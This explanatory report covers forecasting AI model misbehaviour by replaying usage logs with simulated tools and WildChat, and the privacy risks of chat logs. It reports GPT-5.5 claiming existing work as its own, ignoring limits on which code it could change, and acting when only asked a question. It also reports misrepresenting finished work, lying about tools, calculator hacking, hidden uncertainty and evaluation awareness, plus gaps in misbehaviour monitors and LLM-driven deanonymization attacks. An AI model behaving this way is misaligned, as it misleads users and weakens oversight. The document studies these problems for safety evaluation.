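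To replay a chat, a developer mainly needs the text of the conversation. A coding agent's session can also include hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and outside services. By the time of the replay, someone may have rewritten a file or shut down a service. If the new model opens a file that the old one never opened, the log has no recorded response to return.

If the developer let the new model use the live systems, testing whether it deletes data or leaks secrets could cause those harms. RealClawBench and Harvest avoid this risk by rebuilding a workspace for each of a few hundred tasks. But forecasting rare misbehaviour takes many thousands of sessions, most of which were never meant to become self-contained tasks.

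Williams and colleagues instead use a second language model as a *tool simulator*. When the new model issues a command, the simulator writes the output that the real tool would probably have returned. They give the simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new model issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result. It can adapt that result for a similar command. The record also preserves failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
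- **The codebase as it was at the time**, including files that the developer had not yet added to the project's history. The simulator can run commands on this copy, in an isolated environment, and report what actually happens.
- **A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions**, which shows what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would have returned, but can't change anything.

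Suppose a developer asked the old agent why a test was failing. If the new model reruns the test, the simulator can run it on the copied code. If the model looks up a colleague's bug report, the simulator can fetch it. But if the model sends the fix to a live server, which the old agent never did, the simulator has to invent the server's reply based on similar replies in the database.

### Testing whether the simulation looks real

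The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used its coding agent, Codex. They sampled randomly, only from sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 replayed the final turn of sessions that GPT-5.4 had handled.

An LLM judge based on GPT-5.4 then read the start of each session, along with the real and simulated versions of the final turn in random order, and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

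The judge was right 88.4% of the time against the unaided simulator, so it could recognise a poor imitation. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and a model may miss its own mistakes. The researchers also had AI agents adjust the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this judge, while strengthening the judge in turn. A different judge might find signs of imitation that this one misses.

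### What the realism test says about forecasts

A simulation can look real in almost every session and still give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real sessions, but a flaw in the simulator always prevents the misbehavior. Even if the judge spots every real session with misbehavior and guesses on the rest, it will be right only 50.05% of the time (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5). The simulator would seem to pass the realism test, even though it would forecast a misbehavior rate of zero.

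The recorded session is also least useful when the new model does something the old one did not. The simulator has to invent the most in these cases, which are the ones a developer most wants to know about.

A more direct check is to replay a model on its own traffic and compare the rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the simulated and real rates agreed "just about, within error bars". This is better evidence for the forecasts than the realism test, though error bars for rare behaviour can be wide enough to include large differences. The check also tests the simulator under favourable conditions, because a model is more likely to repeat its own commands than another model's.

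OpenAI had already used an earlier simulator, which had access to the codebase and the original session, for the GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026. A judge picked the real session 52.5% of the time. OpenAI had both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 replay the same sessions and rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse in several categories, mostly because of minor misbehaviour. It was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what code it could change, or act when the user had only asked a question. Each model reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached 4.

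Those severity figures depend on an automated monitor, which may underrate kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this by removing each category in turn from the instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity 3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss a serious new problem even after the monitor had flagged it. OpenAI was working on extra review for unusual cases with lower ratings.

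A simulated tool can also make a model suspect it is being tested. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one person replied that models mention being evaluated when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it. This happens in real sessions too, but a simulator that contradicts its own earlier output would add to the problem. Such contradictions might help explain why GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol showed more evaluation awareness in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks than the original sessions did.

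All of these results come from OpenAI's own staff, whose work and permissions differ from customers'. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.5 results as a signal about internal risk rather than a direct measure of safety outside the company.

Developers can also use agent logs to build tests from known failures, rather than replaying a representative sample. In an account of its safety work on long agent sessions, OpenAI describes turning failures it had observed into adversarial tests, and reports that better performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Such tests can concentrate on serious failures, but, like Challenging Prompts, they don't show how often a failure will occur.

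### Replaying WildChat instead of private logs

Developers generally can't give outside auditors the conversations they would need to forecast a model's behaviour, because those conversations are private. The best evidence about how the model will behave therefore stays with the developer, which has an interest in releasing the model. The developer also measures the real rates afterwards, so outsiders can check neither the forecast nor the outcome.

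OpenAI's researchers tested WildChat as a substitute for real ChatGPT traffic, since its users had agreed to have their conversations published. They took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations, had recent models write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The sample kept the ordinary mix of requests, unlike WildBench, which selects hard ones. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

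The paper by Williams and colleagues reports results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A companion blog post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, adds o3 and GPT-5, which changes some of the figures.

| | Paper (three models) | Blog post (five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all categories | 2.44× | – |
| Correlation with real rates | – | 0.65 |
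| Comparing models | Picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 within a category |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour, judge sees the reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| The same, reasoning hidden | 3.1× | 4.0× |

In the paper, forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic had an average error of 1.75×, clearly lower than the error from WildChat. But the gap is modest given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old and written for much weaker models.

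Some forecasts miss by much more than the average error. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. A forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies is therefore compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 2 to 220. Forecasts this imprecise can separate very common failures from very rare ones, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a specific rate is acceptable.

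As with the forecasts from private traffic, a high overall correlation is easy to get. The ranking within each category is more informative because it shows whether an auditor can use WildChat to identify which models are more prone to a given failure. With five models, swapping first and third place and leaving the rest in order gives a rank correlation of 0.6. The observed average of 0.57 is well above chance, but an auditor would often get the order of two similar models wrong. The paper's 63.9% success rate supports the same conclusion, since guessing would give 50%.

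WildChat also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real rate, even though its data collection ended more than a year before the model was released.

### What outsiders lose when the reasoning is hidden

Developers usually don't show outsiders a model's raw chain of thought, so the researchers hid it from the judge to imitate an outsider's position. The error rose slightly in both analyses, and in the paper the difference was not statistically significant.

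The effect was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled. This makes sense because a judge that sees only a confident answer cannot tell that the model was uncertain. Seeing the reasoning helps the judge less when the failure is visible in the reply or the tool calls.

Real auditors would have further disadvantages. In the blog post, OpenAI ran both the WildChat replays and the real traffic through the same safety systems. An outsider who reaches a model through its API may not get the same safeguards as a ChatGPT user, and so may measure different behaviour. The results also cover only OpenAI's models, and WildChat came from users of earlier ones. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would predict the behaviour of other companies' models as well, and they encourage other developers to run the same comparison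 on their own traffic.

### Why WildChat is worse for agent-related failures

Sheahan and Carroll consider six of their 19 categories closely connected to agents: misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as those in the other 13.

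That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of only 3.6× across the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures must use different kinds of average, and a few very large errors probably account for most of the 37. Errors in the six categories were also significantly larger on a measure that allows for chance in rare events, so averaging doesn't explain the whole gap.

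The most likely explanation is that WildChat contains few situations in which these failures can occur. People who used a simple chatbot in 2023 rarely asked it to carry out a long job with tools, so a replay gives the new model few chances to misreport such work. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent use is much less common than in Codex, so WildChat might predict the failures of coding agents even less accurately.

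Better public data would have to come from people using agents. SWE-chat's coding sessions are one possibility, but an auditor would need the matching code and a tool simulator to replay them realistically. The choice of collection would also matter because JetBrains found that public collections differ widely in what users ask for. Someone with private logs would then have to check whether the public sessions predict real rates. Sheahan and Carroll ask AI companies to run this kind of check for openly shared, consented datasets.

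### The comparison with Petri

A public dataset also lets auditors test different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 then checked each reply for anything it judged misaligned. They gave it no list of categories, because companies have different standards for acceptable content.

They compared the resulting ranking with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing alignment. Petri generates artificial multi-turn conversations to test whether a model will deceive people, help with misuse, undermine oversight or try to preserve itself. These conversations are designed to provoke dangerous behaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests.

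Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings. These numbers would result if one model moved past two others and the other models stayed in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Models may have a general tendency towards safe or unsafe behaviour that shows up in both everyday conversations and high-stakes scenarios. If so, auditors could use an inexpensive test on ordinary chats to learn about dangers that never appear in those chats. Alternatively, common failures may dominate both scores. A model that invents facts, ignores instructions or agrees to too much will do badly on either test, even if it would never try to undermine oversight. In that case, Petri's overall score would still be useful, but it would not isolate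 the dangerous behaviour it was built to find.

The WildChat score almost certainly reflects common failures, since 10,000 everyday prompts give a model very few opportunities for sabotage. It is less clear what the Petri score reflects. Researchers could test this by ranking the models only on Petri's most serious findings, such as attempts to undermine oversight, and checking whether that ranking still matches WildChat's. If it no longer did, that would favour the second explanation.

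Much of the agreement could also arise because both methods show models improving from one generation to the next. A list of models by release date might agree fairly well with either ranking, so comparing models released at about the same time would be a harder test. The agreement also depends on identifying the models correctly, and Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some names in the published Petri chart from release dates.

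The judge could have favoured OpenAI's models too. Replacing it with o3 reversed only five of 105 pairs in the full ranking, but o3 is also from OpenAI and may share the bias. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against this bias, since a strong preference for one company's models should have made the two rankings differ.

### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

Auditors would not need a substitute for private logs if companies let them work with the real ones. Evaluators gained much more access during 2026, but most of the access companies have described covers models, training and internal tests rather than customers' conversations.

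METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought in early 2026. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that it had similar access, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

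In October, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. That phrase alone does not establish whether the team can read users' conversations.

Auditors may also be unable to publish evidence they are allowed to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected the supporting evidence. Readers of an audit based on private logs would probably have to rely on the evaluators' judgement in the same way.

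OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, but doesn't mention customers' conversations.

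METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using records from training and testing. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can read transcripts from training and evaluation runs, among other material, but its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more and will report what OpenAI refuses.

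The project that comes closest to working from usage logs is by Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other questions, they will investigate whether models have tried to subvert oversight during internal use. For this they will need evidence from employees' real work with the models, the same kind of traffic that OpenAI used to test its tool simulator.

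Critics say the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms don't meet that commitment.

The WildChat results suggest that evaluators should ask for recent usage logs as well as raw reasoning, which companies have been relatively willing to share. In the paper, using WildChat instead of recent traffic made the forecasts clearly worse, while hiding the reasoning had a smaller and uncertain effect. The two comparisons cover different categories, but they suggest that recent logs may be more useful than reasoning for forecasting how often a model will misbehave. The reasoning remains important for detecting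 deception.

An auditor may be able to use the conversations without reading them. The company could run the auditor's judge on its logs and return only the number of flagged replies in each category. The auditor could then compare those counts with a forecast made before release. The auditor would still need some way to verify that the company had used the right logs and left nothing out, which an evaluator inside the company could check more easily.

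## Consent and privacy in usage logs: from the AOL release to Clio

If developers published their usage logs, anyone could build tests from them and check the developers' forecasts. But the people who wrote the messages would bear the privacy risk, as customers of the American internet company AOL found in 2006.

### The AOL release

In the summer of 2006, AOL posted a large file of web searches on its research site, hoping that academics would use it. AOL's *500k User Session Collection*, the description that came with the file, reports 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts between March and May of that year. Each line gave the text of a query and the time. If the user clicked on a result, the line also gave the result's rank and the site's domain.

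In the file, AOL had replaced each user's screen name with a number and stripped most punctuation from the queries, but had not filtered their content. Every search from one account carried the same number so that researchers could study how people refine their searches. This also let anyone read three months of one person's searches in order.

In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, New York Times reporters Barbaro and Zeller (2006) describe how they identified this user from her searches. She had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular housing development, and several people with the surname Arnold. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed they were hers. The place names and surname together narrowed the candidates to a few people in a small area, though no single search would have identified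 her.

The log was also misleading. Arnold had searched for "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", but she told the reporters she often looked up medical conditions for her friends. An insurer reading the log might have wrongly concluded that she was ill, and a neighbour might have correctly guessed that a friend of hers was ill, even if that friend had never used AOL.

Internet News' *AOL Leaked Search Queries* (2006) reports that, according to AOL's spokesman, the company posted the file on 31 July and removed it the following Sunday. He called the release "a screw up" that nobody had properly vetted. Other people had copied the file before AOL removed it, and copies remained online for years. AOL's chief technology officer resigned, and the company settled a class action in 2013. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) alleged that AOL had released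 at least two sets of search data.

### What people tell chatbots

A search query is usually a few words long, but a chatbot user may paste in a whole email, contract or program, along with whatever personal details it contains. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in WildChat, the public collection from which WildBench takes its tasks.

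The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, with no more than one from each IP address. They used a commercial Microsoft service to search the text for personally identifiable information, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. GPT-4 then labelled what each user wanted and whether the conversation touched on a sensitive topic, such as health, sexual preferences or a visa application. The researchers checked 20 positive labels in each category by hand and dropped categories with an accuracy below 70%. The remaining topic labels were right 87% of the time on average.

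The detector found personal information in more than 70% of the sample, even though WildChat's creators had already run software to remove it. That software relied on fixed rules and often missed details in an unusual format. Almost 15% of conversations mentioned a sensitive topic that the detector was not designed to find. Personal information also appeared in requests that seem harmless, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests.

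The 70% figure overstates how many people revealed something private. Most of the detected items were names of people and organisations, and many WildChat users asked for stories, whose characters have names. The detector also mistook some pieces of code for web addresses. But the researchers also found genuine disclosures, including a passport number and access keys for online services. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says they reported the sensitive examples to WildChat's creators, who then removed more information.

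More recently, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied users' complete histories instead of single conversations. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, they paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate everything they had typed into ChatGPT. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. This rate can't be compared directly with WildChat's, which is a share of conversations rather than messages. The typical user had disclosed some personal information within the first 14% of their history.

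Many disclosures in usage logs concern people other than the user. A user who asks for help with an email from a colleague may have agreed to share the conversation, but the colleague has not.

### Why removing names leaves people identifiable

Ordinary details can identify a person in combination. Suppose a user's conversations reveal three unrelated facts, each true of one person in a thousand. In a country of 300 million, the expected number of other people who match all three is 300,000,000 × (1/1,000)³, or 0.3, so anyone who matches is probably the user. Facts about a person are often related (a marine biologist is more likely than average to live near the sea), so identifying someone may take more than three, but a long chat history contains far more.

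In 2006 two reporters did this matching by hand, but a language model with web search can now do much of it. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, 125 of them with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientist interviews to specific published works and, in some cases, to a single person. With so few interviews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 47%.

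Scientists are easy targets because they publish descriptions of their work under their own names. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people who were not scientists. A first pass produced a named individual for 61 interviews, and a rerun of some unresolved cases added 11. These 72, or 5.8% of the interviews, were candidates for further checks rather than confirmed identifications.

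Confirming such matches is difficult because researchers usually don't know who the interviewees were. For this reason, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which attacked the scientist interviews in a different way, reports an uncertain success rate. An attacker may not need certainty, though, and a wrong match can harm the person it names.

A log may reveal a user's demographic traits even when nobody can name the user. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked a freely downloadable model to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. Its F1 score, which combines how often the guesses for a group are correct with how many of the group's members are found, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, where 1 means every guess is right.

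Place names may have contributed to the country score. The paper's introduction describes removing named places and people, but its methods section describes using name detection only to count disclosures, not to choose which messages the model sees. The model might therefore have seen a message about buses in Lagos.

The model's errors followed stereotypes. It mistook half of the women for men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. As with Thelma Arnold's medical searches, users risk being exposed or falsely described.

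Public chat logs can also link a person's conversations, as AOL's numbers did. WildChat gives each conversation a code derived from the user's IP address, along with an approximate location. WildBench used this code to keep only one conversation per device, but a reader can also use it to collect every conversation from one address. An attacker has less to combine if a test contains only one conversation from each person.

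### Who agreed to what

The datasets behind usage-derived evaluations differ widely in the permission their builders had. In the table, "not stated" means the builders' published accounts don't address the point.

| Dataset | Who agreed to what | What the builders removed | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors accepted terms of use that allow release | Names and other personal details they detected | About a million conversations |
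| WildChat | Visitors clicked to accept publication and sharing | Personal details that software detected; IP addresses replaced by codes | About a million conversations, with approximate locations |
| RealClawBench | The employer authorised research use; individual consent not stated | Personal identifiers, passwords, private links and company details | 281 rewritten tasks with files and verifiers |
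| Harvest | Not stated | Not stated | Method, scores and a few quoted prompts |
| K-Bench | Users accepted general terms of service, without separate notice or opt-in | Nothing from requests or attachments | Rubric and results; detailed scores promised |
| CursorBench | Not stated | Not stated | Mainly scores |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT replays | Users whose settings allow use for improving models | Account identifiers and identifiable information | Aggregate results |
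| OpenAI's coding replays | Sessions came from employees; individual consent not stated | Not stated | Aggregate results |

WildChat's users gave the clearest permission. *AI Fiction in the Wild* quotes the second of WildChat's pop-up messages: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." But a person who clicks OK before typing anything can't know what they will later reveal, or what future software will be able to infer from it.

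In the two workplace datasets, the employer's permission matters most. Lv and colleagues state that the organisation behind RealClawBench authorised the research in advance under its rules for employee data, and that internal privacy and ethics reviewers approved the release. People reviewed every task, and a final audit of all 281 found no personal identifiers, passwords or proprietary files. The builders rejected tasks they could not make safe without changing the meaning. But employees may find it hard to object to such a project, and their coworkers might recognise a task that looks anonymous to an auditor.

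In describing Harvest, *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) does not discuss the developers' consent or the removal of personal details. The prompts stay inside Meta, except for a few fragments in the paper.

K-Bench raises harder questions because its requests left the company that collected them. K-Dense's terms of service permit it to analyse what users submit for product research and evaluation. Brueckner and colleagues disclose that they replayed each request, with its attachments, through nine outside model providers without removing personal information or checking for it. The services were set not to retain the data or train on it, which limits later leaks, but the requests still went to companies that the users had not chosen. Keeping a test private stops the public from seeing users' requests, but the company and its suppliers can still see them. Of the 178 tasks, 59 concern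 clinical work and health, so some attachments may contain details of patients, who would not have agreed to K-Dense's terms.

### How opt-in and opt-out skew a sample

A company with an opt-in system uses only the conversations of people who actively agree, while one with an opt-out system uses everyone's except those of people who object. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, examined the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train their models on consumers' chats unless the user opted out.

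The ChatGPT replays use data from users who "allow" OpenAI to use it, but under an opt-out system those users include people who have never opened the relevant settings page.

Both systems can bias a test. Let m be the share of traffic that is missing from the log. If a type of request makes up a fraction a of the traffic in the log and b of the missing traffic, the log misstates its true share by

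bias = m × (a − b)

Suppose 10% of traffic is missing because users opted out, and health questions make up 5% of the remaining conversations but 20% of the missing ones. The true share is 6.5%, so the log has a bias of 0.1 × (5 − 20), or −1.5 percentage points. Suppose instead that only 10% of traffic comes from people who opted in, and health questions make up 2% of their conversations and 7% of everyone else's. The bias is then 0.9 × (2 − 7), or −4.5 points. The two groups differ less in the second example, but the error is three times as large because 90% of traffic is missing instead of 10%.

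The bias can also go the other way, since WildChat's anonymity may have attracted sensitive requests. A few heavy users also strongly influence which tasks appear most common. Story writing ranked first in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but it fell behind explanations, information retrieval, coding and editing when Mireshghallah and colleagues took only one conversation per IP address.

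An opt-out system usually gives a more representative log than an opt-in system, but weaker evidence that users agreed. A developer could reduce this tradeoff by asking a random sample of users for explicit permission and recording how those who refuse differ from those who accept, without keeping the messages of those who refuse. Business customers would still be missing if their contracts exclude such use, as they are missing from OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts.

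### How Clio summarises conversations

Developers can also learn from logs without showing anyone the conversations. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). Clio uses language models to turn a large set of conversations into a browsable map of topics, and Anthropic first applied it to a million Claude.ai conversations.

Suppose a tenant named in the chat asks Claude to help write a complaint to a landlord about damp. Clio processes the conversation in these steps:

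1. **Extraction.** A model writes a short description of the request, with instructions to leave out private details. The result might be "help writing a complaint about housing conditions". Clio also records properties such as the language and the number of turns.
2. **Clustering.** Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers. The tenant's conversation joins others about housing disputes.
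3. **Minimum group sizes.** Clio discards a group unless it contains enough conversations from enough separate accounts. One person who writes about the same unusual problem a hundred times should not get a topic of their own.
4. **Naming.** A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each group and writes a title and summary, again with instructions to omit private details. Clio then arranges the groups into broader categories.
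5. **Automated audit.** Another model checks the summaries and removes any that might identify a person or a small group.

Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations it had generated on known topics. Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with about 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier and often cover several subjects, so this figure may not apply to them. Anthropic also used a model to check for private information at each stage of Clio's processing, and found less at later stages and very little in the final output.

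That test checked for accidental leaks. *Cliopatra* (2026) examined a deliberate attack, in which someone submits conversations designed to be grouped with a target's conversation and to make the group's summary reveal what the target said. The researchers tested the attack on artificial medical conversations, not on Anthropic's live service. An attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom could extract the person's medical history in 39% of cases. A minimum group size gives little protection when the attacker writes most of the conversations in the group, and the automated audit missed serious leaks.

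### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards depend on language models following instructions and on nobody manipulating the groups. *Differential privacy* instead puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what a system publishes. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

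P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

If ε is 0.5, including a person's data can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely (e^0.5), apart from a small allowance δ. This limit holds regardless of what an attacker already knows or which conversations the attacker adds, a protection that Clio lacks.

A common way to achieve this is to add random noise to counts. If each person contributes one conversation and ε is 0.5, a standard method adds an average error of 1/ε, or two conversations. If each person can contribute up to 20, the noise must be 20 times as large, for an average error of 40. An error of that size hardly affects the count for a topic with 10,000 conversations, but it can exceed the entire count for a topic with 30.

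*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chat logs. The system groups conversations with a differentially private method, then uses noisy counts to choose keywords that are common within each group. A language model writes the summary from these keywords without seeing the conversations. For the housing disputes, it might receive "landlord", "damp", "repair" and "letter". It could work out the general subject from these, but not that tenants often forget to say how long the problem has lasted. The summaries may also miss rare topics entirely.

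The loss is most serious for safety, because a method that hides any one person's contribution will also hide a dangerous failure that happened to only one person. Differentially private summaries can describe common use, but developers need other ways to look for rare but serious risks.

### Why summaries can't supply test items

A topic summary such as "Complaints about housing conditions" doesn't contain a request that a model can answer. It doesn't show the tenant's wording, the earlier messages, any attached photographs or which facts the tenant forgot to mention. These details make usage-derived items different from expert-written ones, but Clio is designed to remove them because they can also identify people.

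Summaries can still improve a test by supplying the weights for a demand-weighted score like RealClawBench's. But somebody has to write the test items or ask a language model to invent them. The result is a curated evaluation with a realistic mix of topics, and its invented users may explain themselves more clearly than real ones do.

A developer that needs real requests can run a test inside its own systems and publish only the scores, as OpenAI does with its replays. This exposes less than releasing the conversations, but the developer must still store them, and stored conversations can end up in court.

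### The order to hand over 20 million chat logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers asked for a sample of users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had already ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had deleted. That general duty ended in September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

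In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. It proposed to search the sample itself and provide only the relevant conversations. The publishers argued that they needed the whole sample, since conversations without their articles would help show how common copying was. A representative test needs ordinary requests as well as difficult ones for the same reason.

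Wang rejected OpenAI's objections in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The court found that users' privacy was sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that restricts who can see the logs. Unlike AOL's file, the conversations were not to be published. But users had not agreed to share them with a newspaper's lawyers and could not prevent it through their privacy settings.

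The case gives developers a reason to delete logs quickly, which conflicts with using them for evaluation. OpenAI's forecasts require recent conversations, but not necessarily old ones. A developer could keep a rolling sample for a few months and then keep only the results, but it couldn't then recheck an old forecast with a better judge.

### Reusing logs under the GDPR

A company that collects conversations to answer users' questions may later want to turn them into a benchmark. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from later using it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

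The GDPR requires companies that want to use personal data for a new purpose to consider how closely that purpose relates to the original one, the context in which they collected the data, how sensitive it is, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards in place. A company that originally relied on consent will usually need to ask again. Testing whether a chatbot's next version answers users' questions properly is close to the users' purpose in asking them, while publishing the questions or sending them to several other companies is much further from it. K-Dense doesn't report whether any K-Bench requests came from people in the EU, so it is unclear whether these rules apply to its test.

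The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research. It treats research with suitable safeguards as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, and its preamble counts privately funded work as research. A company still needs a legal basis, and health data has additional protection. The company would also have to show that its benchmark is research and not just product development or marketing.

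The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Data counts as anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time required and the available technology, so a dataset's status can change after its release. WildChat collected its conversations in 2023 and 2024, when linking one to its writer might have taken an investigator days. The attacks on Anthropic's interviews suggest that an AI agent can now link some conversations to their writers cheaply, and nobody can recall the copies that researchers have already downloaded.
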